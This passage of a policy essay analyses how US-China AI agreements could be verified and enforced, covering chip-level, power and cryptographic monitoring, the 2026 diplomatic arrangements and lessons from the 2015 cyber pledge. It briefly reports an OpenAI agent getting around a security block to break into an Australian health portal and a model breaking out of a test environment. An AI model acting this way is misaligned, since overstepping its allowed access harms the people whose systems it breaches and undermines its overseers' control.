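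A photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing, but inspectors can find out more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. In the simplest case, a country would switch its chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them turn back on. If so, governments could already verify a pause, but only by giving up everything else those data centres do.

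### Checking what the chips computed

A less drastic agreement would let the chips run and check what they compute. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes proving that chips only run permitted models (inference) from proving that training stays within a limit, and considers the second arguably more demanding technically. A complete ban on training may therefore be easier to verify than a cap, though much harder to get anyone to accept.

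The chips themselves could keep the records. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all introduced or announced security features that can restrict which software a chip runs or produce a signed record of what it ran. Baker and colleagues expect the existing versions to be hackable. Each government would also have to trust chips that the other country's companies may have designed.

External devices avoid some of that difficulty. A network tap copies the data that pass between chips. Inspectors can then repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such devices, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is piloting this on one rack of Nvidia chips. It also says that another company, Lucid Computing, has equipped racks in a research cluster for a government-funded team to attack,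 and that the team publishes its findings, including negative ones. These trials are useful, but one rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

Power sensors have worked well in the laboratory. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to record the current that an AI chip drew over 23.4 hours while it was idle, training a model or running one. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It caught all 188 episodes hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

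That false-alarm rate is excellent for one chip. But if it held separately for each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a full-size system would have to combine readings or ignore brief alarms. The detector also depends on an initial recording that contains only permitted work. When the operator was already training during that recording, the detector could miss hidden training later without any sign of trouble, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording.

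Cryptography offers stronger evidence but requires much more computing. Anthropic and outside researchers have built FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements to slow AI development. But producing them took roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. At the lower figure, proving one answer in a hundred would increase total computing by about 70 percent. A proof about one answer also does not show what the neighbouring chips were doing.

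Auditors could start with the simpler task of checking how AI companies use their computing power. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies report how much they devote to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and let outsiders audit the figures. Lifland thinks nearly every way of slowing AI development needs such an inventory, because a cheater could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

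Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies' own logs would not be reliable enough for this, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's computing, the error at a company with a million chips would be equivalent to 60,000 chips, well within Barnett's range for training a leading model.

All these checks involve inspecting a company's most valuable secrets, including the weights that a new pledge might forbid anyone to steal. Baker and colleagues propose sealed computers, examined by both sides, that would take in a company's data and release only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail". Governments may still prefer to exempt whatever they least want inspected. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive checks. Military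 data centres would be an obvious candidate for a similar exemption.

### Asking the people involved

A large training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies, which would need little preparation.

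Nobody knows how well this would work against a determined government. It depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Someone in China or in a classified American programme would take a serious personal risk by speaking to foreign inspectors. Still, relatively few researchers are capable of advancing the most powerful models, and Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret project without anyone noticing. A secret project would be easier to staff if AI systems did the research themselves.

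### Does intent still matter?

A simple limit on AI training avoids one problem that made the 2015 pledge hard to enforce, the need to prove motive. A training run above the limit breaks the agreement whether its owner wants to cure diseases or design weapons.

It may also be easier to hold a government responsible for violations on its territory. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring it to report them. Since it should usually discover them before foreign inspectors do, a failure to report would suggest it was complicit. That inference is more reasonable for a huge data centre than for a few people with laptops, although a government could still say a company had deceived it.

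The problem of intent returns if the rules become more selective. Suppose an agreement limits research that makes AI more capable but allows safety research. The same experiment could serve both purposes, just as a stolen chip design can serve more than one. Dean and Larsen devote a supplement to where to draw the line. Limits on using AI to do AI research raise a similar difficulty. Many companies already scan for forbidden uses of their models, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that adding AI research to the list would be easy. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the scans cover everything.

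There is at least some shared interest in working on these problems. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese scholars, call for research on verification that both countries can trust. They also acknowledge that the available methods vary in maturity and need further testing.

### What cheaper training would do

The physical advantage of training limits is likely to shrink. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both rates to a run that needs 100,000 chips today, assuming the run's length and the type of chip stay the same.

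| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency rises 3-fold a year | Chips needed if it rises 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 1 |

The bottom right-hand figure is only illustrative, since a large model might not fit on one chip and such rapid progress may not last. But even at the slow rate, a run that now needs a giant data centre would fit in an ordinary building within about three years. Faster chips would shorten that time.

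Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep a particular AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They would use it to monitor the most advanced systems, giving governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could limit chip production or restrict research that makes training more efficient. Restricting research would raise much of the same verification problem as the 2015 agreement, because a better algorithm consists of an idea and a few files, which inspectors cannot photograph.

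Distributed training, which spreads one run across many smaller sites linked by a network, can make each site too small to attract attention, but the run still needs a large number of chips in total. It therefore mainly defeats satellite and power monitoring, while records of who bought the chips remain useful. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored site may have, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic between sites. Competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks, and a lower size threshold would mean inspecting many more ordinary businesses.

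How easily inspectors could verify AI commitments depends most on whether anyone has already trained a dangerous model. Before then, they can look for tens of thousands of chips working together. Afterwards, they would have to look for a copied file running on a few chips, with no more evidence than the people who hunted Chinese hackers had in 2015.

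## What would make an AI accord last longer than the 2015 pledge?

An AI accord would be more likely to last than the 2015 pledge if both countries gave something up and each was prepared to respond when the other cheated. In 2015 only China had to change its behaviour, and Washington shelved its main threat once it had Xi's promise. The two governments' 2026 arrangements are mostly agreements to talk, which leave little for either side to violate.

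### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China had already tried official talks on AI when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on it. According to the state broadcaster CCTV's *World Weekly* (2026), Biden and Xi agreed to the earlier talks in San Francisco in 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. CCTV's timeline lists no further round of talks before Trump's visit.

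Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the first details. China's official list of results, posted by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), covers AI in its seventh point. The two governments would set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and establish a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced much the same, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, though the Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

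Accounts of the incident channel differ. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already running. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, thought it might only mean that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier would phone each other in a crisis. He also cited a WIRED report that Trump had not approved a more formal version and that China had been noncommittal. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Most likely, it is little more than an arrangement for two senior officials to phone each other.

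The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said in the same speech that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there seems to be no public account of whether the November round took place or what came of it. Xinhua's Chinese report of the leaders' meeting does not mention a round, but it quotes Xi as calling for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control.

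The evidence for the understanding on military AI is Bessent's account. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's report does not mention military AI, and no joint text seems to exist. The understanding is therefore weaker than the Lima statement, which both presidents affirmed.

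### How this compares with 2015

| Feature | 2015 cyber agreement | 2026 AI arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' backing | Both presidents announced it together | Both governments listed it after a state visit; Trump opposes AI regulation |
| Precise promise | No hacking to steal business secrets for companies | None in the September texts; an unwritten understanding on military decisions |
| Deadline | First ministerial meeting by the end of 2015 | Next exchange in November 2026; no date for the channel |
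| Review meetings | Twice a year, to review requests for help | A dialogue with no published schedule and no promise to review |
| Hotline | Agreed in 2015, in operation by December 2016 | Agreed, but apparently informal so far |
| Penalty | None in the text; a sanctions order in reserve | None in the texts |

The 2015 agreement was stronger in almost every respect, yet it lasted only two or three years. The one clear advantage in 2026 was that the leaders met more often, three times that year.

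Most people who drew lessons from the 2015 pledge, including Silvers, Mussington and Porter, were writing about hacking, not AI. Applying their lessons to AI is an inference, and it is least reliable where a model or a training run differs from a stolen blueprint.

### Pressure after the signing

Washington obtained the pledge by threatening large Chinese companies with sanctions, and it seems not to have made a comparable threat since, even though the MSS kept hacking.

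A government that weighed only costs and benefits would keep a promise as long as

gain from cheating < chance of being caught × chance of a response once caught × cost of the response

The values in this table are made up, but they show which part of the calculation went wrong.

| Situation | Gain from cheating | Chance of being caught | Chance of a response | Cost of the response | Expected cost | Promise kept? |
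|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive partner | 10 | 80% | 80% | 30 | 19.2 | Yes |
| Partner looks away | 10 | 80% | 20% | 30 | 4.8 | No |
| Perfect detection, but partner looks away | 10 | 100% | 20% | 30 | 6 | No |
| Perfect detection, certain response, bigger prize | 50 | 100% | 100% | 30 | 30 | No |

The second row resembles 2017 and 2018, when security officials knew about the attacks and did little. Better detection would not have changed the result much, but a milder, automatic penalty might have. An automatic penalty of only 15 would raise the expected penalty in that row to 12, enough to outweigh the gain.

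The last row is the hardest for AI. If a government believed that a secret training run would give it a decisive lead, ordinary sanctions would not deter it. Real governments are less calculating, and nobody outside Beijing knows whether anyone there weighed the MSS's thefts this way.

Still, Chinese hacking stayed low through 2016 although Washington had not imposed the sanctions it threatened, so pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Applying pressure has also become riskier for the United States. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An American president who threatened sanctions over a broken AI promise would have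 to expect shortages at home.

### What both sides would gain

Xi had his own reasons to restrain hackers in 2015, and once those reasons faded, the pledge gave China's Ministry of State Security little reason to hold back. An AI accord would last longer if both governments continued to want the result.

The United States and China already share an interest in avoiding accidents between their armed forces. In September 2026 CNN reported that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that spring to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a column on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN relied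 on four sources, and the Pentagon would not comment.

Wang Zhiyuan suggests that this near miss led to the incident channel, noting that American and Chinese negotiators met two days after CNN published the story. Neither government has linked the near miss to the channel. Rudd says the negotiators had already agreed on the channel in principle in May, so the story can at most have sped up the talks.

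Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher whom CCTV quotes in the same programme, argues more broadly that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country today wants AI to take over. That is a good reason to expect cooperation to prevent a takeover, but a weaker reason to expect the United States or China to slow down, because each would gain most if only the other did so, and each may think itself the more careful.

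Even a promise that lasts only while both sides benefit from it could affect what they do, because officials within a government can disagree. An AI promise could give cautious officials in both capitals something to cite against their colleagues, as Xi's promise may have done in 2015.

### Narrow words and vague ones

The 2015 pledge was narrow, which helped Beijing accept it but also left room to evade it. The weakness of the 2026 texts is that they are vague. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Wang Zhiyuan reports that the two sides disagree over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and that China is unwilling to let Washington define the term alone.

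Vagueness suits both governments for now. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared the two official accounts of the May summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington publicized deals while Beijing publicized a doctrine, and they meant different things by "stability".

The understanding on military AI illustrates the risk, because published accounts of it differ. AsiaOne reports Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI, while Udinmwen limits this to major ones. Xinhua reports that AI should remain under human control, without mentioning military use. The first version would arguably forbid a missile-defence system from firing by itself, the second might not, and the third is vague enough to allow almost any reading. In 2015 the two governments at least published closely matching texts. Publishing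 one text in both languages is a minimum requirement, and the understanding on military AI does not yet meet it.

More precise wording would not have stopped APT10, since some of its thefts probably broke the 2015 pledge as written. For a hotline, a tight definition could even do harm if it kept officials from calling when they weren't sure an incident qualified.

The duty to report is where firm wording would help, and a recent case shows what it would need to include. CCTV reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gathering Australian health data got around a security block and broke into a government health portal. OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia by email on 10 September. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have shortened the delay by some weeks, but much of the delay came before the company knew. Beijing and Washington would therefore also have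 to require their developers to look for such incidents.

### Keeping the talks going

The 2013 cyber working group and the dialogues that followed it all ended when relations worsened. The AI talks in Geneva seem to have stopped after one round, and the American presidency changed hands soon afterwards. Given this record, anyone designing a new channel should plan for relations to worsen again.

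The 2026 arrangements depend heavily on trade relations. Officials discussed AI during September's economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The main American figure is the Treasury secretary. At the Washington summit, the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, ABC News reported. If the truce collapsed, the officials who are supposed to answer each other's calls about AI would also be fighting over tariffs.

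But moving AI away from the trade negotiators might leave nobody powerful responsible for it. The Joint Dialogue had its own ministers and agenda, and it still ended. Trade officials meet often and have their presidents' attention. The link between AI and the trade talks has survived some friction so far. Wang Zhiyuan notes that China came to the September talks less than two weeks after American agencies had accused six of its companies of distillation, and that the US trade representative had kept chip export controls off the agenda. That is encouraging, although the accusation was easier to overlook because it carried no sanctions.

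Changes of government are more predictable. Obama had 16 months left in office when he announced the pledge, and Trump had about 28 at the September summit. If the channel is really an arrangement between Bessent and one vice-premier, it could end sooner, when either man changes jobs.

The Moscow–Washington hotline had a firmer basis, a memorandum that American and Soviet officials signed in June 1963. By CCTV's account, an encrypted telegraph link was in service that August. The American and Chinese militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but that is separate from the AI channel. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told ABC News that the emphasis on such working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

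For AI, this would mean giving the job to duty officers, setting meeting dates well in advance, and agreeing to hold the meetings even during disputes. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could include these rules. A government determined to cancel the talks would still do so, but it would have to cancel them openly instead of letting them fade away as the cyber dialogue did.

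### Giving something up

Obama asked Xi to stop stealing secrets for Chinese companies, which the United States said it did not do for its own. This made the pledge easy for Washington to sign, but it left Washington with nothing to take back when China cheated. It could not realistically retaliate in kind, because that would have meant stealing secrets for American companies.

A mutual limit on AI training would be different, because each country could answer a violation by resuming its own work. That threat would be credible, since AI companies would be eager to resume, and it would not depend on sanctions. But carrying it out would restart the race that the limit was meant to prevent, and a country that had been cheating for months would start ahead.

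Equal limits also rarely burden both sides equally. Wang Zhiyuan cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the leading American model beat the leading Chinese one in only about 55 percent of direct comparisons. Those models are already out of date, but the problem remains. A freeze at today's level would preserve whatever lead the Americans have, while a slightly higher ceiling would let China catch up and leave the United States little room to advance. This matters less when the two countries are closer in capability.

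The two sides might instead make different concessions. At White House talks in September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua. That sounds like a complaint about export controls, and Beijing might well ask for chips in return for restraint. Washington would find that trade much harder to accept than the 2015 pledge.

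Both governments already use the word "reciprocity". In May the White House described the relationship as resting on "fairness and reciprocity", and China's September list has the same phrase with "respect" in front. A reciprocal promise on AI would take longer to negotiate, but a government that is giving something up has more reason to watch whether the other side is doing the same.

### Who wants an accord?

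Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, wants the two governments to agree on safeguards that keep AI under human control, and would accept an understanding to act in parallel. He calls the September summit a choice of "ceremony over action". As evidence, he cites OpenAI's announcement, around the time of the visit, that it had paused training its most capable models after one broke out of a test environment. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, asks for less. He told CCTV that the company had discussed something basic and practical, along the lines of the Cold War "red telephone". An analysis from Fudan University (2026), written after the May summit, describes the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising.

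The Trump administration prefers talks without commitments. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. After meeting Xi, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xinhua, by contrast, reported that Xi asked for joint efforts against misuse. The contrast remained in November, when Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Xi's language is warmer, but it includes no offer by China to accept limits.

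Bessent has made the best case for talking. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" while the two countries went on competing. Such talks demand little of either country and create no commitments to violate. But the history of the cyber talks gives reason not to expect a firmer agreement to follow from talking alone, since Beijing made its promise only under pressure.

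Others doubt that promises between the two countries will hold. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, urged Washington to avoid strategic concessions in the relationship as a whole and to get China to carry out earlier commitments. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the May summit had doubts about the American side, writing that the new "constructive" language would hold only if the Trump administration stayed pragmatic, and that "for how long" was an open question.

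The 2015 pledge gives their doubts some support, since the MSS seems to have broken it from the start. But the United States still benefited when the army's hackers stayed quiet, because every company they left alone kept its secrets. Partial compliance with incident reporting would also help, since a government that disclosed half its accidents would still give useful warnings. With a limit on training, however, one successful secret run could defeat the purpose. Fear of cheating is therefore a much better argument against starting with a training limit than against starting with a duty to report incidents.
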